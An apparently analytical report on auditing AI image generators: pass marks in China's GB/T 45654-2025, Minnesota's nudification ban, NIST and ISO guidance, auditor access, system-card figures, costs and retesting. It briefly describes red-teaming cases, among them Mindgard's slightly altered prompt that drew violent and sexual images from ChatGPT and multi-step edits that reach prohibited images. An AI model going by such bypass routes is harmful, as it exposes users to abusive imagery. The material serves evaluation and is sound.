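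| Requests the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

If the model misses any of these marks, that part of the assessment is "non-compliant". Some parts also require paperwork. For example, a model with perfect output still fails if its provider has no written rules on labelling generated pictures as AI-made.

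Together, the two refusal tests would catch both a system that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing. Checking the output with both software and human reviewers is also useful. Suppose 15% of a model's pictures are harmful and the software misses half of them. The model would pass the software check, with 92.5% of its pictures rated acceptable, but fail the human check, because careful reviewers would find only about 85% acceptable.

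The 90% mark allows 100 harmful results in 1,000, but it may be stricter than it looks. It applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, meaning the model's direct output before any further processing. Filters on finished pictures could remove many of the failures before a user saw them, so a provider that tested only the finished product would face an easier test. The questions are also meant to provoke harmful content, so ordinary users should see it less often.

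The 90% pass mark does not allow for sampling error. A model whose true rate is 89% would still reach 90% in about one in six samples of 1,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a provider would need a sample rate of about 92%.

### What the standard would miss in an image model

The overall score can hide a complete failure on one subject. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only 50 are about gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could produce a sexist picture for all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed every other question. If it failed every question on three kinds of discrimination of that size, it could still score about 92.5%.

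A model can also pass the refusal test while refusing every question on one topic. The bank of requests that the model should answer must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics, among them ethnicity, gender, age and health. If a bank of 500 has only the minimum 20 questions on ethnicity, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that refused all 12 and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 4%, which is within the limit. An auditor should therefore report results for each risk and topic separately, although the standard requires only the totals.

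The count of discriminatory pictures also can't detect a skew across a set of images, because the provider checks each result separately for discriminatory content. A respectful picture of a male engineer contains none, so a model that never draws a female engineer could get a perfect score. The provider writes its own criteria for recognising each risk and could add a rule about sets of images, but the standard doesn't require one.

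For products that generate both text and pictures, the question banks must cover both, but there is no minimum number of picture requests. A chatbot's provider could meet the total of 2,000 with mostly text questions. This gap doesn't affect an image-only service, since all of its questions would be requests for pictures. The training data rules are stricter because the minimum sample applies to each type of data.

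Auditors in other countries will find some of the standard's values unacceptable. Its first group of risks includes harming the national image, and it requires models to refuse requests that obviously invite such content. An auditor elsewhere might count many of those refusals as censorship. Auditors can still use the standard's sampling method without its list of risks.

### Is the Chinese standard really voluntary?

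The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the law doesn't directly require anyone to follow it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration. While it was still a draft, Bit Wise predicted in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that it could become binding in practice. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial regulators often demanded more than the draft did. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase benefits when compliance looks difficult, but its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

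Providers can run the tests themselves or hire a firm of their choice, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired one. When a provider tests its own model, the regulator's later tests are the only outside check. The draft required no red-teaming, and the final version still measures harmful output with question banks, so a provider could pass without anyone having tried to trick the model by repeatedly rewording a request.

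There are also doubts about how strictly companies follow the standard. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions whether authorities can enforce the more demanding measures, given how fierce competition is in China and how rapidly new models are released there. But under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

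### Minnesota's ban on nudification

In the United States, Minnesota's ban on nudification has come closest to forcing image companies to test for a particular harm. It covers website operators, software developers and others. According to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it prohibits them from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original did not show. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

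Minnesota's nudification law passed by 197 votes to 1 and took effect on 1 August 2026. A few days earlier, xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of Grok, sued to block it. The company argues that the law is an overbroad, content-based ban on speech and that xAI's own rules already prohibit such images, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company*. It also claims that platforms would be liable even if they took "good faith and state-of-the-art steps" to prevent the images, according to Mealey's' *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026).

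In a court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that xAI was asking the court to strike down the whole law before anyone had enforced it, which requires a stronger case than challenging one application. The office argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many constitutional applications, and had not shown that the unconstitutional ones outweighed them.

The lower court twice refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban. In its September ruling, it found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's delay in suing undermined its claim of urgent harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October, however, a federal appeals court paused enforcement while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals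 Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it is unclear whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional.

An EU provider can use a low failure rate as evidence that its safeguards are adequate. If xAI is right about liability, a company in Minnesota might use the same evidence to decide whether to offer a photo editor, but it would still be liable for any pictures its safeguards failed to block. Because no test can rule out occasional failures, a cautious company might remove the editing feature for users in the state.

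There is a case for such strictness, because the victim suffers the same harm however carefully the company tested. But it gives companies less reason to pay for better tests, apart from the failures those tests would help prevent. A law could reward thorough testing with a lower penalty while still letting victims claim damages.

### Other American duties

Other American laws apply to image generators without requiring an audit. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A general image generator would normally fall outside that ban because it has other purposes. The Act does encourage testing, by giving a company a defence if it finds its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. A company also has a defence if it finds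 the violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the federal profile described below.

California's AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026, covers how large providers mark and detect AI-generated media. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both laws address images that have already been generated, so a developer can comply without measuring how often its model produces such images.

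### New York City's bias audits

New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, covers only software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion, so it doesn't apply to image generators, even those used to illustrate job advertisements. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer can't use the software it covers unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

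The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / highest selection rate for any group

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.28/0.40 = 0.7. The city requires the employer to publish that figure but sets no minimum, so an employer can't fail the audit because the ratio is too low. Other discrimination laws may still apply.

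Requiring employers to publish audits has not, by itself, produced much visible auditing. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and outsiders can't see which tools they use, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation and these figures don't give a compliance rate.

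A later review of enforcement was also unfavourable. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

A similar law for image generators would avoid one of these problems, since anyone can see whether a company offers a public image generator. It would still need to specify which prompts to test, because an image model has no natural group to count like a hiring tool's applicants.

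### NIST's generative AI profile

US federal guidance on testing is voluntary. The main document is the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards. The profile adds to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks and covers 12 risks, including harmful bias, abusive sexual content and dangerous or hateful material.

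The profile treats bias in images as a known problem, noting that text-to-image models show too few women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. For each risk, it suggests actions such as measuring performance across demographic groups, red-teaming the system and recording the limits of each test. But the bias benchmarks it gives as examples are for language models, so auditors of image models have to find or build others.

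The profile also suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds and use them when deciding whether to release a system. This is sound advice, and Smith and colleagues found that most studies of image bias lack such thresholds. But the profile leaves the numbers to each organisation, so two developers could follow it equally carefully, find the same share of women in their systems' images of engineers, and make opposite decisions about release.

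NIST's treatment of bias may change. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's general AI framework.

### The international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess its risks, consider how its systems affect people, document how it tests them and correct problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets these requirements, but the certificate does not cover the images its model produces.

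ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets competence and impartiality requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers can meet these requirements without having generated any images to test a model, and the people who do test image models don't need to meet them.

Two other documents deal directly with bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) is a technical report that describes where bias comes from and how to measure it. Most of its measures were designed for systems that make decisions about people. One of them, equalised odds, requires a classifier to be equally accurate for every group:

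P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = b)

where Y is the correct answer, Ŷ is the classifier's answer, and a and b are two groups. This makes no sense for "a photo of an engineer", which has no correct gender. It does make sense for the attribute classifier that labels the pictures. An auditor can check whether the classifier recognises women equally well among people who look Black and people who look White, and the same for men.

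ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) explains how to reduce unwanted bias in classification and regression, tasks where a model assigns a category or predicts a number. Image generation is neither task, but the auditor can apply the document to the tool that labels the generated images. Reducing bias in that tool would make the audit's results more reliable.

Applying each document to the running example shows more clearly how they differ. The auditor has 400 pictures of engineers, and an estimated 25.3% of them show women.

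| Document | What the auditor would do | Verdict on the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Check each picture for discriminatory content | Pass, if no individual picture is discriminatory |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Compare the share of women with the developer's own threshold | Pass or fail, depending on the developer's choice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Check that the developer has a process for such problems and follows it | None |
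| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nothing, because it applies to certifiers | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Choose a suitable measure of bias | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Reduce bias in the labelling tool | None |

Only the Chinese standard sets a pass mark, and the model would meet it without any check on the share of women in its images. A developer could truthfully advertise compliance with several of these documents and still have no evidence about whom its model draws, so buyers should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

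### Standards in preparation

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act. Unlike the ISO technical report, it is meant to contain requirements. It will be used mainly for high-risk systems, so it is more likely to cover an image generator in a surgical device than one in a design app. Providers of high-risk systems choose their own thresholds, but the standard could at least require them to justify their choices.

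China is also leading work on an international standard for responding to the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and tampering with training data. The state news agency calls it the first international proposal of its kind (新华网, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, 2026). The standard's title describes it as a guide, and guides normally make recommendations instead of setting requirements. It could still spread parts of the Chinese approach, such as separate question banks for harmful and harmless requests, to countries that would not adopt the Chinese list of risks.

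## Access, independence, cost and changes after release

Buyers often have to take a developer's test results on trust, because outsiders can't repeat the tests. How much an independent auditor can establish depends on what the developer lets them examine.

| Question | Prompts alone | Weights | Training data and filter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the product show for ordinary prompts? | Yes, for the version tested | Only for the model without the product around it | No |
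| How often do forbidden images reach users? | Yes, for the requests tried | No, but they show what the generator draws without filters | No, but they show what the filters should block |
| What causes a skew? | Rarely | They can narrow it down | They show whether the model copied it |
| Were there illegal pictures in the training data? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the pictures are on a list of known files |
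| Could brief retraining restore a suppressed ability? | No | Yes | No |

### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. An auditor who can only send prompts can't test the parts of a system separately, which makes it hard to explain a failure or predict where it will recur. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and briefly retrain the model to see what it could still do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

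Figures in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 support this argument. The company tested the standard "instant" mode and thinking mode with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, then checked how many of the forbidden images its safeguards would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
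| Forbidden images that the safeguards caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Forbidden images missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

With the filters working, the two modes fail at almost the same rate, so someone who could only send prompts would not see that instant mode relies much more heavily on them. If the filters stopped working, more than a fifth of such prompts would produce a forbidden image in instant mode, compared with about a fifteenth in thinking mode.

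An auditor can make simple measurements of bias with prompts alone. Deeper access matters more for explaining a skew or finding out what a model could do without its safeguards.

Developers have reasons to refuse access. Leaked weights can't be recalled, and anyone who has them can run the model without its filters. Publishing the exact filter settings would help people get around them. Training data may contain personal information, trade secrets or pictures subject to copyright claims. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't rule out letting a few auditors work on the developer's premises.

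OpenAI has begun to allow this. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it names four outside organisations that will assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure on-site environment: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. A similar arrangement could give an image auditor separate access to the generator and the filters, though demographic bias is not one of the three announced subjects. The assessors also depend on the company's continued cooperation.

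### Account bans and protection for researchers

Terms of service usually forbid users from getting around safeguards, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. In 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the researcher Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen's account, then banned him again when he continued the tests from a new one.

A ban can stop an audit halfway through. Fear of a ban can also bias the results, because an auditor may avoid the most revealing prompts. Legal action is a more remote risk. In 2020, a US federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. But that ruling doesn't require a company to keep a researcher's account open.

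Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by their prompts, so under the proposal universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and someone independent could review suspensions.

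Progress since then has been mostly voluntary. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI bias and other flaws from the law against bypassing digital locks. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their own systems and agree not to take legal action over it. No country appears to give people who audit image models general legal protection of this kind, and Britain's planned testing defence covers only specific offences and authorised testers.

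### What OpenAI and Google publish

Until outsiders have better access, much of the public evidence will continue to come from developers' own reports, known as system cards or model cards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 covers two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare. Forbidden images got through in 1.09% of tests for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6.

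Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers the model that Google markets as Nano Banana 2. It lists the types of safety test that Google ran, including red-teaming and evaluations by staff outside the development team, but gives none of the results. It does give image quality scores for nine abilities, each with a margin of error. The known limitations include blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but none concerns the depiction of people.

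Google DeepMind refers readers to the parent model's card for more safety details. The company's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports safety results as changes from an earlier model, such as −2.3% for text written in response to images. Without the starting rates, readers can't calculate how often either model fails, and a score for text reveals little about generated images.

| | OpenAI, Images 2.0 | OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
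|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images that got through | 0.87% and 0.84% | 1.09% and 1.41% | Not given |
| Bias in depictions of people | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Test prompts | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Sample sizes for safety | Totals only | Not given | Not given |
| Error rate of the automated labels | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Harmless requests refused | Not given | Not given | Not given |
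| Pass mark for these tests | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The missing bias figures are a step backwards for OpenAI, whose March 2025 card for an earlier image generator compared the variety of gender, race and skin tone in that generator's images with that of DALL-E 3. OpenAI still examines group differences elsewhere. The card for its CSAM image classifier includes a section on demographic performance (OpenAI, 2026).

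The missing sample sizes also matter, but readers can partly reconstruct them. For sexual content, OpenAI reports failure rates of 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0. The smallest prompt set that fits all three rates has 193 prompts, with 1, 2 and 4 failures, so the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% may be a difference of three images.

OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. If two models are equally safe and three prompts change outcome between them, the chance that all three changes favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its reductions in forbidden images reaching users, overall or by category, is statistically significant.

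The reported rates for extremism could have come from a set of as few as 39 prompts. With a set that small, Sunburst's failure rate of 0.00% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Readers also can't compare the cards with each other. On the April test, 0.87% of images from Images 2.0 in instant mode would have got past the safeguards. On the September test, the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards between the tests. Sunburst, the newer model, had a lower rate than Images 2.0 on the same September prompts, at 1.09%, but a reader who compared that with April's 0.87% would wrongly conclude that it had performed worse.

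The grader is another source of uncertainty. For the April card, OpenAI took the consensus of ten automated judgements per image, which reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. The card contains no comparison with human labels.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders have reported problems that these figures don't show. NewsGuard found an 80% failure rate when it tested OpenAI's generator, far above the 0.35% that OpenAI reports for Sunburst on political content. But OpenAI counted only images that broke its own policy, and many images that support a false claim may not break it.

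In 2026, the British security company Mindgard slightly altered a popular prompt for making funny pictures. According to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), ChatGPT responded with sexualised and graphically violent images, although the prompt looked harmless. Malwarebytes reports that Mindgard told OpenAI in May and had apparently received no answer when it published its findings in June. OpenAI later said that it had acted. The case shows why outsiders need a reliable way to report what they find. It doesn't prove that the failure rates in OpenAI's card were wrong, because a fixed set of prompts can't include every wording that people will invent.

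Dai and colleagues reported refusal rates for Google's model that are missing from the company's model card. Google's own tests may have produced similar figures, but the public can't check this.

### What an audit costs

Generating the images is fairly cheap. An audit of 43 occupations needs about 21,800 images for a five-point margin of error, including the correction for labelling errors. The estimate below assumes 4 to 13 cents per image, roughly the 2025 launch prices of Google's Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro. Prices vary with model, size and quality, so an auditor should substitute the current rate. The labelling costs are also assumptions.

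| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 21,800 images | 4 to 13 cents each | $872 to $2,834 |
| Label them with a vision-language model | 0.1 cents each | $22 |
| Have people check 2,000 of them | Three people per image, 15 seconds each, $15 an hour | $375 |
| Have people label all of them instead | The same | $4,088 |

With automated labels and a human check, the total is about $1,300 to $3,200. Someone still has to choose the targets, write the prompts and investigate odd results, and a month of a specialist's time would probably cost more than that. The 376,000 images in BiasIG, a larger benchmark, would cost about $15,000 per model at 4 cents each.

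Time is less of a problem than it used to be. OpenAI says the Flare version of Images 2.6 takes at least six seconds to generate a low-quality image. At that speed, generating 21,800 images one at a time would take about 36 hours, and sending several requests at once would shorten this. But low-quality images may differ from those most users see, so the auditor shouldn't choose that setting only to save money.

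### Harm to reviewers

Safety audits may require someone to look at harmful pictures, and the table doesn't include the distress this can cause. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to content moderators who said that their work had damaged their mental health. The Mindgard researcher quoted by Malwarebytes was disturbed by a generated picture of a dead woman, and by the thought that it might derive from photographs of real victims.

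White-box tests can expose reviewers to far more harmful material than tests of the finished product, because they can bypass its filters. In OpenAI's instant mode, 22% of adversarial prompts produced a forbidden image before filtering. At that rate, a reviewer who checks all the results from 3,000 prompts would see about 660 forbidden images, compared with about 26 with the filters on.

Auditors can let an automated judge label the images first and show people only a sample, though this leaves them less certain about the judge's mistakes. They can also alter the images people see, which Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan, of Google, tested on working moderators in 2019. Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact of the work, but blurring them completely made the work difficult. Greyscale images can't be used to judge skin tone, but they may be enough to tell whether a picture shows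 a severed limb. Reviewers should also be able to refuse a category, limit their hours and get counselling at the employer's expense.

### Tools for organising the images

Thousands of images are hard to review, even when they are harmless. *Vipera* (2025) describes a tool that helps auditors explore large sets of images. It uses scene graphs, which list the objects in each image and their attributes, and stacked bar charts, which show how often each attribute value occurs. In a set of images of engineers, for example, an auditor could move from the people to their clothes and see how many wear helmets. The tool also uses a language model to generate suggestions for what to examine next.

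A user study suggested that the tool was usable and helped people find new problems. Participants differed in how they used the visual aids and the suggestions, which is a reason to offer both. But inaccurate labels can still lead auditors to the wrong conclusion. The suggestions may also miss relevant biases, as those in *TIBET* did, so auditors should look at some images before they read the suggestions.

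Another tool, Try Before You Bias, lets people test models hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Vice and colleagues used it for their study of 103 models. The tool works only if the model's files include a standard index, and it doesn't measure how a model depicts people.

### How an audit goes out of date

An audit result can become outdated soon after publication. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 are dated 140 days apart, and Images 2.6 followed 57 days after the 2.5 card. An auditor who spent two months on Images 2.5 would have finished after its replacement arrived.

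A product can keep its name when its model changes. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google Pics, an image-editing product, began switching to a new model, Nano Banana 2.1, on 16 November 2026, and that the rollout could take up to three days. An auditor collecting images during the rollout could have mixed pictures from two models in one sample. Google announced this switch, but a company can also change a product without telling anyone. Version names can also confuse auditors. OpenAI, for example, kept the names Flare and Sunburst for Images 2.6.

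A system can change even if the image model stays the same. Park and colleagues made Qwen-Image's output less biased by rewriting only its system prompt, and a careless rewrite could make it more biased. A company can also loosen a filter overnight. In systems that search the web before generating an image, such as the thinking mode of Images 2.0, the same prompt may produce a different picture because the search results have changed.

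New features require new tests. OpenAI (2025) listed transforming one image into another among the new risks when it added image generation to GPT-4o. A user who edits in several rounds can reach a prohibited image through steps that each look harmless. If a tester tries 10 wordings at each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible sequences, so testing single prompts covers very little of what users can do. OpenAI has now added GIFs, which need separate tests because a still image can't show whether a character moves in a sexualised or demeaning way.

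People other than the original developer change downloadable models after release. Vice and colleagues counted about 56,240 text-to-image models on Hugging Face, and their study covered about 0.2% of them. Many are adapted from a few base models and need their own audits. Gaussian probing can screen adapters for one kind of abuse, but nothing comparable exists for bias.

### What a retest rule would need

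A rule on retesting would have to define which changes require it. Requiring a full audit after every small adjustment would discourage developers from fixing faults quickly, while a rule that applied only to models released under a new name would miss most of the changes above. One workable rule would base the required tests on what changed.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Full bias and safety audit |
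| New prompt rewriter or system prompt | Full bias audit and a sample of the safety tests |
| New or adjusted filter | Harmful and harmless requests, with refusal rates for each group |
| New editing or animation feature | New tests written for that feature |
| Adapter included in the product | Full audit with the adapter attached |

The developer would need to give each combination of model, prompt rewriter, filters and settings its own version number and attach that number to every image. Otherwise an auditor can't tell which system produced the results. The developer should also keep the previous version available for a while, so that auditors can run the same prompts on the old and new versions.

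Outsiders could watch for unannounced changes by repeating a small test. Suppose an auditor generates 400 images of engineers each week and compares the share labelled as women with the original result. A test at the 5% level would detect a fall from 25% to 15% about 95% of the time, but a fall to 20% only about 40% of the time. Over a year, 52 such tests would produce two or three false alarms on average, so the auditor should follow up any alarm with a larger test before accusing the company of changing the model.

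Some audit prompts should stay secret and change regularly, because a developer could otherwise tune the product to pass them. The rest should stay fixed so that results can be compared over time.

The rule must also specify what happens after a failure. For a hosted product, the developer could restore the previous version within a set number of days. That remedy doesn't work for downloadable weights, because people who already have a copy can keep using it. The audit before release is therefore much more important for downloadable models.
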